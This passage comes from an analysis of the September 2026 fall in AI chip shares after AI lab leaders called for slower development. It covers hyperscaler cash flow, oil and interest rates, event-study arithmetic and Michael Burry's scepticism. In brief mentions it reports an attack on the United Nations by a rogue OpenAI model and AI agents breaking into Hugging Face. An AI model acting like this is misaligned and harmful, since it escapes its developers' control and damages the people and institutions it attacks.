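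American shares also fell later that day. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) cited the war between the United States and Iran and an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model. Prices had largely recovered from the lab leaders' warnings by then, but news about AI safety could still unsettle investors.

### Compared with the July selloff

The fall in Korean shares on 14 September was modest by the standards of 2026. The Kospi lost 3.26%, compared with 10.84% on 28 July, and SK Hynix lost less than half as much as it had on 28 July. After the September fall, the Kospi was still 18% above its 29 July close.

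The recovery from July's falls was also much slower. On 22 September the Kospi was back above its 11 September level but still about 6% below its last close before the first big July fall, ten weeks earlier.

The Nikkei followed much the same pattern. It fell 4.03% on 17 July, leaving it more than 11% below its record close of 25 June, according to News On Japan's *Nikkei Enters Correction as Chip Rout Deepens*. By 29 July, after another loss of 1.49%, it had fallen to 61,434.19, according to News On Japan's *Nikkei Falls Again as AI Selling Offsets Broader Market Recovery*. On 14 September, it closed about 3% above that level.

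An even closer comparison for Tokyo is 26 June, when the Nikkei lost 4.15% after reports that OpenAI might delay its share listing. News On Japan's *Nikkei Tumbles As AI Rally Reverses* reports that SoftBank led that fall as well. In September, Altman confirmed the delay and called for slower AI progress on the same weekend, but the index lost only 0.81%. The June fall was larger partly because the news was fresh and came one day after a record high, when many investors had large profits to take. By September, investors had had eleven weeks to get used to a possible delay.

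American chip shares are the exception. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell more than two and a half times as much on 14 September as it did the night before the Seoul market's fall of 28 July, which was so steep partly for local reasons. A slowdown at the American labs would threaten the whole supply chain, including the equipment, testing and networking companies listed in New York.

### Compared with the DeepSeek selloff of January 2025

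The best-known earlier shock to AI shares came on 27 January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a model that seemed to match leading American ones while using far less computing power. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, and the company lost about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company.

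Nvidia fell 3.4% on 14 September 2026, about a fifth as much in percentage terms. To lose $590 billion in a fall of that size, Nvidia would have had to be worth more than $17 trillion, far more than any company has ever been worth.

The gap is narrower for chip shares as a group. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost about 9% in January 2025, so its fall of 5.86% in September 2026 was nearly two-thirds as large. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 3% in January 2025 but only 0.56% in September 2026. The chip index fell about three times as far as the Composite in 2025 and ten times as far in 2026. Investors sold much of the technology sector along with Nvidia in 2025, whereas in 2026 they sold chip suppliers and bought some of the suppliers' customers.

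### "Plunged" or "slipped"?

Reuters wrote that AI-linked stocks had "plunged worldwide". Venema (2026) used a milder word for the same day in *Stocks Slip on AI Safety Worries, Rising Oil Prices*, but was describing the American market as a whole.

SoftBank, Teradyne, Coherent and Astera Labs each lost more than a tenth of their value in a day, so "plunged" is a fair description. The word is also defensible for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, because a fall of almost 6% across an entire industry is rare, but "fell sharply" would be safer. Nvidia's fall was sharp at most. The Nasdaq 100 lost 0.82%, which is too little for either description, and the Nasdaq had risen by slightly more than that on the previous trading day.

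## Why did chipmakers fall while some of their biggest customers rose?

By late morning in New York on 14 September, Nvidia's shares were down more than 3%. Intel, AMD and Marvell, which designs chips for data centre networks, were down between 5% and 6%. Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, although all three spend heavily on AI. Amazon, the fourth hyperscaler, was down about 1.6%, Roytburg reported.

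### Did the split last until the close?

Most chipmakers stayed down. Marvell's loss had grown to at least 7.1% by the close, according to the German investment site BÖRSE ONLINE, while AMD recovered slightly.

Alphabet and Meta very probably extended their gains after late morning. They are by far the largest companies in the S&P 500's communication services sector, which closed up 2.79%, more than either had gained by then. If they had not risen further, the sector's telephone and entertainment companies would have needed very large gains to produce that figure. It is harder to tell how Microsoft finished the day, because its sector, technology, also contains Nvidia and fell.

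Many companies with no part in building data centres rose too. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, reported that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, even though the index went down. The index gives more weight to larger companies such as Nvidia, which was the heaviest drag on it that day.

### Luria's cash-flow argument

Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst, explained the split to Roytburg. As long as AI keeps improving exponentially, he argued, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, he predicted, "they'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have." They would still earn money from their existing data centres, so their revenue and profits could keep rising while their capital spending fell, which would raise their free cash flow.

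The money these customers stopped spending would have been revenue for Nvidia and other suppliers. A supplier cannot make up the loss by cutting its own capital spending, because it has little to cut. Nvidia's capital spending was $6.1 billion in its last financial year, according to *AI绑架美股七姐妹* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Six of its large technology peers together spent more than $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

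To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a hyperscaler takes in 100 of cash from its operations each year and spends 90 on data centres, all with one supplier. It then cuts that spending by a third.

| Invented figures | Before the cut | Spending cut by a third | Same cut, and operating cash falls by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's operating cash | 100 | 100 | 80 |
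| Hyperscaler's capital spending | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Hyperscaler's free cash flow | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Supplier's sales | 90 | 60 | 60 |

The hyperscaler's free cash flow quadruples, and the supplier loses a third of its sales. Luria's argument leaves out that a slowdown might also reduce the hyperscaler's business. The last column includes such a loss, and the hyperscaler's free cash flow still doubles. The benefit would disappear only if its operating cash fell by 30, as much as the spending cut.

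Alphabet's actual cash flow was even tighter. According to Huxiu, it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter and had free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, which implies that its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash. If it had spent a third less on capital projects and generated the same operating cash, its free cash flow would have been about $8 billion.

A halt in building would affect a hyperscaler's profit more slowly than its cash. Companies spread the cost of a data centre over its expected life, as an annual charge called depreciation, so a hyperscaler that stopped building in September 2026 would still be deducting the cost of earlier purchases from its profit years later.

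Luria compared the situation to Amazon's warehouses. Amazon built them rapidly during the pandemic, then cut back, and its cash flow surged because it kept using the space it had already paid for. The comparison works well for a data centre's buildings and power connections, which can last for decades, but less well for its chips, which newer models can outclass within a few years. A hyperscaler could stop expanding for a year or two without much harm, but it would eventually have to replace its chips to keep its customers.

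### Did investors want the hyperscalers to spend less?

Luria's argument explains the rise in the hyperscalers' shares only if investors valued extra cash now above the growth that more data centres might bring later. Investors had shown signs of this in the summer. In August, Huxiu's *华尔街开始质疑科技巨头的AI故事* (2026) reported that they had begun to judge AI spending by free cash flow. After the second-quarter results, shares in Microsoft, which still had plenty of free cash flow, rose sharply, while Alphabet's fell. Apple was an exception, as its shares fell despite record free cash flow.

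The third-quarter results fit the same pattern. Meta's free cash flow turned negative and its shares dropped, although its earnings looked strong at first glance (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Tesla's operating profit fell 56%, but it cut its planned capital spending for the year from $25 billion to $20 billion, and its shares held steady.

These cases are weak evidence at best, because earnings reports contain a lot of other news. For instance, Alphabet's search advertising grew more slowly in the third quarter than investors expected. But the pattern makes it plausible that in September some shareholders welcomed a reason for the hyperscalers to spend less.

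### "Pick and shovel" shares

Adam Crisafulli, head of the investment advisory firm Vital Knowledge, said that "pick and shovel" stocks were hit hardest in early trading, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The phrase refers to gold rushes, when merchants who sold tools to miners earned money whether or not the miners found gold. Here it means companies that supply AI infrastructure. They can profit whichever lab wins, but they need the labs and hyperscalers to keep building.

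Neoclouds also came under pressure that morning, Roytburg reported, along with other companies that depend on constant data centre construction. Luria grouped CoreWeave with Nvidia, even though CoreWeave owns data centres and could in principle stop building and earn money from its existing capacity, just as a hyperscaler could. One likely reason is that hyperscalers rent from neoclouds when they run short of capacity, and would probably give up rented space before leaving their own buildings idle. Much of the cash that neoclouds saved by not building would also go to their lenders.

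There is less evidence on power and construction suppliers. Xinhua reported that industrials fell 1.44%, making them the second-worst sector in the S&P 500. The sector includes makers of electrical and cooling equipment for data centres, but also airlines and hauliers, which suffer when oil is expensive. Clearer evidence comes from networking suppliers such as Coherent and Astera Labs, which were among the day's biggest losers.

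Suppliers' shares fell again in November. Makers of chips and networking gear dropped sharply two days after Americans voted against data centres in local ballots, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Investors feared an early end to the building boom. This supports Luria's view of what suppliers' shares depend on, because the news that week was about permission to build and had little to do with how fast models should improve.

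### Why did Amazon fall?

Amazon's shares fell, which is the obvious problem for Luria's argument. He had named Amazon as one of the companies that could stop building, and his warehouse example came from it.

Amazon's ties to Anthropic may be one reason its shares did not rise. Amazon is a major investor in the lab and rents computing power to it, so slower growth at Anthropic could hurt both its investment and its computing revenue. Ties to a lab cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Alphabet's shares rose even though it has also invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, rose as well.

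Amazon differs from the other three mainly in its huge retail and delivery business. Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, came close to $110 a barrel that morning. The average price of petrol in the United States was nearly $4.32 a gallon, up from $3.18 a year earlier, Choe reported. Expensive fuel raises Amazon's delivery costs and leaves its customers with less to spend. This is the more convincing explanation, though one morning's share price isn't enough to separate the two effects.

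For the hyperscalers, a stake in an AI lab is a small part of a much larger business, so savings on construction could easily outweigh a fall in the stake's value. SoftBank had also invested in a lab, but it had no data centre budget of comparable size to cut. Its shares lost 10.7% by Choe's account, partly because of the delay to OpenAI's listing. SpaceX, which includes Musk's AI lab, fell 2%.

### Would existing data centres keep their value?

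Cloud contracts are a bigger problem for Luria's argument than stakes in labs. Huxiu reported in November that customers had signed for about $677 billion of future services from Microsoft's cloud business, $578 billion from Amazon's and $561 billion from Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest customers.

Contracts on this scale make it hard to stop building. Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it would need more than four and a half years to deliver what it had already sold, even if it signed no new customers. Alphabet had said in July that it was short of capacity, though the backlog alone doesn't prove this because some of the contracts run for many years. A company short of capacity would have to keep building or make customers wait.

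The value of the contracts also depends on the customers' ability to pay. A lab that released new models more slowly might attract fewer users and less money from investors, then ask to delay or reduce its payments. The hyperscaler would be left with data centres it had built for that lab. If several labs cut back together, the price of computing power could fall for everyone.

A slowdown could also make existing data centres more valuable. A chip loses value when better ones replace it, so if companies bought new chips more slowly, their old ones would stay competitive for longer. If the limits applied mainly to training, hyperscalers could use the spare capacity to serve people who already use AI. Intel gained 12.2% in the rally a week after the selloff (The Straits Times, *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat*, 2026). Venema's *Nasdaq Jumps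 599 Points to Hit a New High* (2026) attributed the gains in chip shares to optimism about Muse, Meta's new AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user). Investors evidently expected agents to need a lot of computing power, and Meta could offer Muse without further advances in frontier AI.

Luria's argument therefore works best for a mild slowdown, in which the labs keep growing and paying their bills but need less new capacity. In a severe slowdown, the hyperscalers would lose revenue along with their suppliers.

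### Had chip shares simply risen too far?

Another explanation is that investors had more profit to take in chip shares when bad news came, because those shares had risen much more than those of the largest technology companies. By the end of August, Micron was up 220% for the year and Marvell 185%, according to International Business Times' *NVIDIA's Record Quarter Confirms Chipmakers Are Winning the AI Boom* (2026). A fund that holds the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla) had gained 4%.

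Investors had also switched out of chips in early July, more than two months before Amodei's essay. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 12% in two sessions, about twice its loss on 14 September, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, hit a record. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) reported that investors were moving from chips to software.

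But profit-taking does not explain the pattern of losses very well. Micron had gained more than Marvell but lost less on the day, and slightly less than the chip index. The high prices probably made chip shares more sensitive to the news. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, did not expect a massive slowdown, because the leading labs had recently launched large new infrastructure investments. He still saw a "new, significant risk factor" for chip companies, according to BÖRSE ONLINE. He said they could meet investors' expectations only if construction went decidedly well.

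Software companies rose for a different reason. Intuit gained 5.5%, Autodesk 7.8% and Adobe 5.3%. Choe reported that their shares had fallen earlier because investors feared AI-powered competitors would undercut them, and slower AI progress would give them more time to respond. Microsoft also sells a lot of software, so part of its gain may have had the same cause. Dan Ives suggested that Meta might benefit from extra time to catch up with the leading labs. Luria's argument is only one of several explanations for the hyperscalers' gains, but it best explains why their suppliers fell at the same time.

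### A spending cut or a catastrophe?

Investors could have sold chip stocks even if they thought a slowdown was unlikely, and Luria himself doubted that one had begun. If a deep cut in spending would reduce Nvidia's value by a third, a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of such a cut would justify a fall of about 3.3%, close to the actual fall.

Suppliers would lose less if customers postponed their orders than if they cancelled them. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reported a Wall Street veteran's view that constraints on the boom could make it last longer. If investors want a 10% annual return, delaying all of a company's future profits by one year lowers its value by about 9%, while permanently losing a third of those profits lowers it by 33%.

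Investors were trading on a slowdown, although Roytburg called the split a "doomsday trade". Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from online advertising, so the internet takeover that Amodei feared would hurt them directly, and their savings on data centres would offset little of the damage. If fear of that outcome had dominated trading, their shares should have fallen with Nvidia's. The large gains at cybersecurity companies suggest that investors expected more AI-driven attacks, but not on a scale that would leave customers unable to pay for protection.

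## Was it the warnings that moved prices, or oil and interest rates?

The lab leaders' warnings look like the main cause of the fall in chip shares on 14 September, though investors had other worries that day. Oil was climbing, the yield on 10-year US government bonds touched 5%, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was expected to raise interest rates that week. "Everything investors dislike is happening at once," Roytburg wrote that morning. Oil and interest rates better explain the losses in some other industries, but their effect on chip shares that day was probably small.

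### Oil, inflation and bond yields

Brent crude had cost less than $72 a barrel in early July. On the morning of 14 September it rose above $108, after the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, stepped up their campaign in the Middle East. An attack the previous week had also shut a Saudi pipeline. Choe reported that officials expected it to stay mostly out of service for weeks. Saudi Arabia had used the pipeline to export oil through the Red Sea because Iranian attacks had choked off tanker traffic in the Strait of Hormuz. The price eased around midday and settled at $105.68, only 1% higher than on Friday. Warren Patterson and Ewa Manthey, strategists at the bank ING, noted that "sizable" volumes of oil were still getting through the strait.

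Expensive oil adds to inflation, which was already well above the Fed's 2% target. The Fed's preferred measure, which leaves out food and energy, was 3.3% in the year to July. US consumer price inflation, reported on Friday 11 September, was also high.

Lenders want higher interest when they expect inflation to reduce the value of their repayments. The 10-year yield had risen from 3.97% before the war with Iran began in February to 4.96% late on 11 September. On Monday morning it briefly passed 5% for the first time since October 2023, then fell back to 4.98% as oil prices eased. Most of the rise in borrowing costs had therefore happened before Amodei published his essay, and the yield rose only about 0.02 percentage points on Monday.

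Banks also had bad news. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told a conference that the bank's trading revenue would be roughly flat in the third quarter. He expected investment banking fees of $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion, below the almost $2 billion analysts had forecast. Bank of America's shares fell 5.14% and Goldman Sachs's almost 4%, according to 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮，美债破5%叠加银行利空，美股遭遇三重利空围剿* (2026).

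### What the Federal Reserve decided

By Monday, traders considered a rate rise close to certain. Estimates based on market prices put the probability between 88% (Xinhua) and about 95% (TheStreet Pro's *US Equity Markets Bend But Don't Break*). Traders had also fully priced in a second rise by December.

On Wednesday 16 September the Fed's rate-setting committee voted unanimously to raise its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75% and 4%, its first increase since 2023 (Irwin 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). Twelve of 18 officials expected one more rise in 2026, and four expected two.

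Shares held their gains after the announcement, then fell when the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, spoke to reporters. He said he would be "hard pressed" to describe financial conditions as restrictive, meaning tight enough to slow the economy, and he declined to endorse his colleagues' forecast of one more rate rise. The S&P 500 was down 1% at one point that afternoon, according to Roytburg's *Stocks slide toward lowest level since July after Warsh's hawkish press conference* (2026).

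By the close, the S&P 500 had cut its loss to 0.4%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.2% and the Nasdaq Composite less than 0.1%, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. stocks slip after the Fed hikes interest rates* (2026). On Monday, the Nasdaq had fallen about twice as much as the Dow. When the news was clearly about interest rates, technology shares held up better than the rest of the market, and financial shares led the decline.

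### Why higher yields hurt AI shares

Higher yields reduce the value of a company's future profits just as they reduce the value of a building's future rents. A standard simplified formula shows the effect on a share's price:

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose investors want a return of 9% a year. A company that pays out $1 a share next year and grows by 5% a year forever is worth $1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or $25 a share. One that grows by 2% a year is worth $1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.02), or about $14.30. If the required return rises to 10%, the fast-growing company loses 20% of its value and the slow-growing one loses 12.5%. The faster grower loses more because more of its value comes from payouts far in the future.

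By the same formula, the fast-growing company would lose about 0.5% of its value if the required return rose by two basis points, as the 10-year yield did on Monday. Even the four-basis-point rise at the morning's peak would reduce its value by only about 1%. The required return would have to rise by about 25 basis points to produce the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index's actual fall of 5.86%.

Cutting the expected growth rate by a quarter of a percentage point would have the same effect. Amodei's essay gave investors a direct reason to lower that rate, because he was proposing to slow the technology whose growth had justified the high prices of chip shares. These figures are only rough, since no company grows at one rate forever.

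Higher yields also raise costs for companies that borrow to build. An extra percentage point of interest on $10 billion of debt costs $100 million a year, and the 10-year yield had risen by about that much since February. Neoclouds depend more on loans than Microsoft or Alphabet do, so higher rates affect them more. But the cost rises only on new debt and variable-rate loans, and a one-day rise of 0.02 percentage points adds just $2 million a year on $10 billion.

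The 5% yield level may have mattered more than this arithmetic implies. Analysts cited by 金融界 called it a key psychological threshold. Jake Dollarhide, chief executive of Longbow Asset Management, said that crossing it might force the Fed to raise rates more than once. An investor who expected several more increases could reasonably sell shares on a small move in yields, but would have had reason to sell many other stocks besides chipmakers.

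### How an event study separates causes

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share. They begin with the share's usual relationship to the whole market, which they measure over several months before the event. The key number is beta. A share with a beta of 1.5 typically moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%. The part of the day's change that this relationship does not predict is the abnormal return:

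abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market does not move. It is usually tiny, so this example sets it to zero.

Nvidia closed down 3.36% on 14 September, according to iNews24's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락* (2026), and the S&P 500 closed down 0.48%. If Nvidia's beta is 1.5, which is assumed rather than measured, the market's fall would account for a 0.72% loss, leaving an abnormal return of −2.64%.

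Nvidia's abnormal return does not depend much on the assumed beta. It is −2.88% with a beta of 1 and −2.40% with a beta of 2. Nvidia's beta would have to be 7, far higher than any large company's, for the market's fall to account for its whole loss.

The table applies the same assumed beta of 1.5 to other shares.

| 14 September 2026 | Actual change | Predicted by the market | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
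| Nvidia | −3.36% | −0.72% | −2.64% |
| AMD | −4.40% | −0.72% | −3.68% |
| Broadcom | −4.77% | −0.72% | −4.05% |
| Intel | −5.59% | −0.72% | −4.87% |
| Marvell | −7.32% | −0.72% | −6.60% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% | −0.72% | −5.14% |
| Bank of America | −5.14% | −0.72% | −4.42% |

Something beyond the general market clearly pushed chip shares down. An abnormal return measures how unusual a share's move was, but researchers have to find the cause from other evidence. Bank of America's abnormal return, for example, was larger than Nvidia's, and its most obvious cause was Moynihan's forecast.

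### Why the method struggles with this Monday

Shares often move without any important news, so an abnormal return on one day may be chance. If we assume that Nvidia's daily moves typically differ from the moves predicted from the overall market by 2 percentage points, a gap of 2.64 points is only 1.3 times the usual size. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, one at least that large would occur on about one trading day in five. Economists usually look for a gap of about twice the usual size before they rule out chance.

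The evidence from chip shares as a group is stronger. Shares in all 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell, and the index had its worst day since 1 July. But chip shares tend to move together, so these falls are not independent pieces of evidence.

Another difficulty is that the warnings coincided with news about oil and interest rates. Subtracting the market's return removes the usual effect of that news on all shares, but not any extra effect on companies that are especially sensitive to interest rates. A simple event study would attribute that extra effect to the warnings. Economists can reduce this problem by also measuring how the share normally responds to yields and oil prices, then subtracting those effects.

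The warnings also moved the broader market. Nvidia's losses pulled down the S&P 500, so the essay caused some of the market fall that the method subtracts. But the warnings probably lifted software companies and some hyperscalers, which pushed the index up.

Technology makes up about 40% of the S&P 500's value, according to TheStreet Pro's *Tech-Led Rally Lifts S&P 500 To Best Day Since Early August*. The sector fell 1.67% on Monday, which alone would have lowered the index by about 0.67%. The index fell only 0.48%, so the other ten sectors together must have gained about 0.3%. Much of that gain came from communication services. If that sector is about a tenth of the index, the remaining nine together lost about 0.2%.

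This 0.2% better measures how the economic news affected non-AI shares, because those sectors contain few companies that build or sell AI. Against this benchmark, Nvidia's abnormal return is about −3.1%, more than 90% of its fall.

### Evidence that the warnings caused the fall

The timing fits the warnings well but does not prove that they moved prices. Korean and Japanese chip shares fell as soon as they could trade after the essay was published. Seoul's opening prices also reflected Friday's US inflation report, but New York had already traded on that report by Monday. American shares rose on Friday despite it, helped by a fall in oil prices.

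The pattern of gains and losses is harder to explain if interest rates were the main cause. Rising yields should also hurt many software companies, because investors value them for profits that lie years ahead. Yet ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday gained between 4% and 7.4%. Alphabet's shares also rose, even though it was borrowing regularly to build data centres. Corning, which makes optical fibre for data centres, was among the worst losers, falling 13.74%. A slowdown in AI construction, unlike a rise in bond yields, would explain why Corning fell while Adobe rose.

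When oil prices and bond yields eased around midday on Monday, the main American indexes recovered almost to Friday's level, TheStreet Pro reported. They slipped again later but stayed well above their lows. Chip shares hardly recovered. If oil and yields had caused most of their fall, they should have recovered more at midday.

### Evidence for oil and interest rates

Industrials, utilities and materials extended their recent losses on Monday, though they had little to do with AI. Higher interest rates tend to hurt utilities, because they often carry heavy debts and investors buy their shares for steady dividends, which look less attractive when bonds pay more. Industrial companies pay more for fuel when oil rises. The fall in bank shares is weaker evidence, because Bank of America's forecast gave investors a separate reason to sell them.

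Economic pressure had also been building. The 10-year yield rose for eight trading days in a row up to 16 September. The S&P 500 had gone four sessions without a rise before its gain on Friday 11 September. Rising yields had hurt chipmakers before. On 1 September, nearly two weeks before the essay, Intel fell 3% and Nvidia and AMD slipped during a global bond selloff, according to *Semiconductor Stocks Slide as Global Bond Selloff Lifts Yields* (Moadel, 2026).

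Investors who have been losing money for a week may sell more readily after more bad news. Many had also borrowed to buy shares. According to 金融界, this margin debt reached a record $1.502 trillion in June, about 77% more than 14 months earlier. Higher interest rates make such loans more expensive, and brokers can demand repayment when share prices fall. Oil and rates could therefore have made the reaction to the essay larger, even though there was little new about either that day.

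Amodei's essay was probably the main cause of the rout in chip shares, but it did not cause every loss on Monday. The economic news could easily account for all of the average loss of about 0.2% in the nine sectors least exposed to AI. That news could also explain much of the Nasdaq Composite's early fall of 1.3%, because most of that loss disappeared when oil prices eased.

### How strategists divided the blame

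The strategists quoted that day explained the selloff but did not quantify how much each cause contributed. Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo Bank, emphasised the warnings. She told TheStreet Pro that investors had priced chip shares for strong demand and a "relentless pace of technological progress", so even a possible delay could lead them to take profits. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, also thought the talk of a slowdown had shocked the market, Xinhua reported in *人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低* (2026). He added that shares were entering a seasonally weak period and that the approaching midterm elections could weigh on them.

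Sean Johnstone, another commentator quoted by TheStreet Pro, pointed out that nobody had announced a cut in computing power for training. He thought investors were initially pricing AI debt and chip demand as if pacing AI development could delay capital spending. Deutsche Bank considered a lasting slowdown in AI investment unlikely because competition between companies and countries remained intense. The research firm Bernstein argued that slower model development need not mean less spending on computing. These are reasons to doubt that investors were right to sell, but the warnings could still have caused the selling.

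Like Dollarhide, analysts at the currency broker Gain Capital focused on the economy. They told Xinhua that reports on jobs and prices had been running hot since Warsh's tough speech on inflation in late August, and they expected yields to keep rising if the Fed signalled a second rate increase. This explains the bond market well, but not why chipmakers fell so much more than other companies.

News outlets mostly combined the causes. The German broadcaster ntv, in *US-Anleger fürchten Bremsmanöver bei KI-Entwicklung* (2026), put the AI warnings first and worries about the Fed second. The news agency dpa-AFX, in a report carried by onvista, linked the fall in chip shares to the AI safety debate, and the market's partial recovery to cheaper oil. 金融界 treated the warnings, the 5% yield and Bank of America's forecast as joint causes. The dpa-AFX account fits the day's prices best because it connects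 each cause with the shares it moved.

### What drove Thursday's rebound?

American shares had their best day in six weeks on Thursday 17 September. The 10-year yield fell from 5.01% to 4.93%, slightly below its level before the essay, and Brent settled at $104.82. *U.S. stock market rallied to best day in weeks* (Choe, 2026) reports that Nvidia rose 2.5% and AMD 6.4%. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained 3.14%.

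A longer analysis appeared on the Chinese technology site TMTPost the next day. *AI 减速倡议没能砸垮芯片股* (2026) describes Monday's fall as a rotation out of AI hardware, in which investors lowered their growth assumptions even though no company had cut its orders. It attributes Thursday's rebound mainly to lower interest rates. By that evening, Intel was above its level before the selloff, and Nvidia and Arm were roughly back to theirs.

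Interest rates could explain a good part of the rebound in chip shares without having caused much of their fall. In the simplified formula, a fall of eight basis points in rates raises the fast-growing company's value by about 2%, roughly two-thirds of the chip index's gain on Thursday. Monday's rise of two basis points in rates accounts for less than a tenth of the index's fall that day.

Investors also heard reassuring news about demand around the same time. Jensen Huang said Nvidia's chip sales would double over the next year. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said demand for its processors far exceeded supply, and the neocloud Nebius announced price rises averaging about 20% from 1 October. All three statements were directly relevant to the fear that had pushed down chip shares on Monday.

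## Was the call to slow down cover for slowing growth?

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, thought the lab leaders had invented a noble reason for slowing growth. Other investors sold chip shares because they took the talk of a slowdown seriously.

On the night of Sunday 13 September, Michael Burry wrote on X that it was "self-serving" for executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and the hyperscalers to talk of slowing down. *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger* (Mark, 2026) reproduced his four reasons. First, he wrote that large language models "are not AI and won't be AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so there was nothing to slow down. Second, he argued that competitors were catching up and a slowdown would protect the companies in front. Third, he argued that companies that want to list their shares need hype,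 and that calling a product so good that it could be dangerous is hype. Fourth, he wrote that the talk was "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth" at a time when the listings looked likely to be postponed.

The headline on Mark's story called the companies "panicked", but Burry didn't use that word in his post and accused them of calculation more than panic. He didn't specify whether he meant growth in sales, in users or in what the models can do. His argument includes at least three testable claims: that the labs' revenue growth was slowing, that AI capabilities had stalled, and that a slowdown would help the leading labs financially.

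### Burry's own bets

Burry stood to profit if AI shares fell. A filing by his fund showed options against Nvidia and Palantir, a data-analysis company, as early as September 2025. On 30 June 2026 he disclosed short positions, which pay off if a share price falls, in Nvidia, Tesla and the machinery maker Caterpillar, whose generators were in demand at data centres. Two days later he sold Micron short at $1,051.87 a share, according to *“AI狂欢”末日将至？* (2026), a report on the Chinese site ifeng.

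That weekend he called the AI story a mass addiction. He said it might die by a thousand cuts and that he had seen only a few dozen so far. He also warned that AI chip shares faced a 30% fall. One of his charts showed the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index near the top of its 15-year valuation range, and another showed chip shares far outperforming the hyperscalers that bought the chips.

These arguments were about share prices, and the rout in chip shares later in July partly supported them. They are little evidence about the labs' sales, because shares can be too expensive even while the business behind them grows quickly.

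### Was revenue growth slowing?

OpenAI's growth had slowed by the summer. Its revenue rose only 18% in the second quarter, which left it behind Anthropic on quarterly revenue for the first time (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The technology writer Ed Zitron had published the essay *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) on 8 June. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter.

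The two labs then swapped places. In the table, the first-quarter figures are calculated from the later ones.

| 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Change on previous quarter | Anthropic revenue | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | about $5.7bn | n/a | about $4.7bn | n/a |
| Second quarter | $6.7bn | +18% | $11.6bn | about +144% |
| Third quarter | $10bn | almost +50% | $17.0bn | about +47% |

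Anthropic's figures support Burry. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, so the dollar increase in revenue is a fairer test. That fell too, from about $6.9 billion of added quarterly revenue in the second quarter to about $5.4 billion in the third.

Amodei also published his essay a month before Anthropic first gave investors a third-quarter revenue figure, on 14 October. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Only 18 days of the quarter were left when Amodei published, so he probably knew by then that growth had slowed.

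OpenAI's figures suggest the opposite. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter and sales to consumers had risen 20%, and that each now provided half of revenue. Her numbers are consistent with the totals, since they imply second-quarter sales of about $2.5 billion to businesses and $4.2 billion to consumers, or $6.7 billion together.

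At the end of September, OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion a month, compared with a monthly average of $3.3 billion over the quarter. Its sales were therefore speeding up in the month Altman backed a slowdown. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents.

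The two labs' combined quarterly revenue grew by about $7.9 billion in the second quarter and about $8.7 billion in the third. These sums are rough because, as Dina noted, Anthropic's revenue includes what customers buy through cloud partners, while OpenAI records only part of some such sales. Still, the labs' combined growth slowed in percentage terms but increased in dollars.

The word "uncontrollable" is harder to defend even for Anthropic. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off the company's third-quarter revenue. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 51% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. Shortages of computing power may explain more, because Anthropic disclosed that it had at times wanted more than cloud providers would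 supply. Growth of 47% a quarter is still extremely fast, and would multiply revenue more than four and a half times if it continued for a year.

### Had capabilities stalled?

Whether large language models will ever become AGI depends on the definition, and no result from 2026 settles it. Amodei's proposal didn't depend on the answer, because he wanted to slow the models' improvement, which people can measure whatever they call the models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were built on the kind of system that Burry didn't consider AI.

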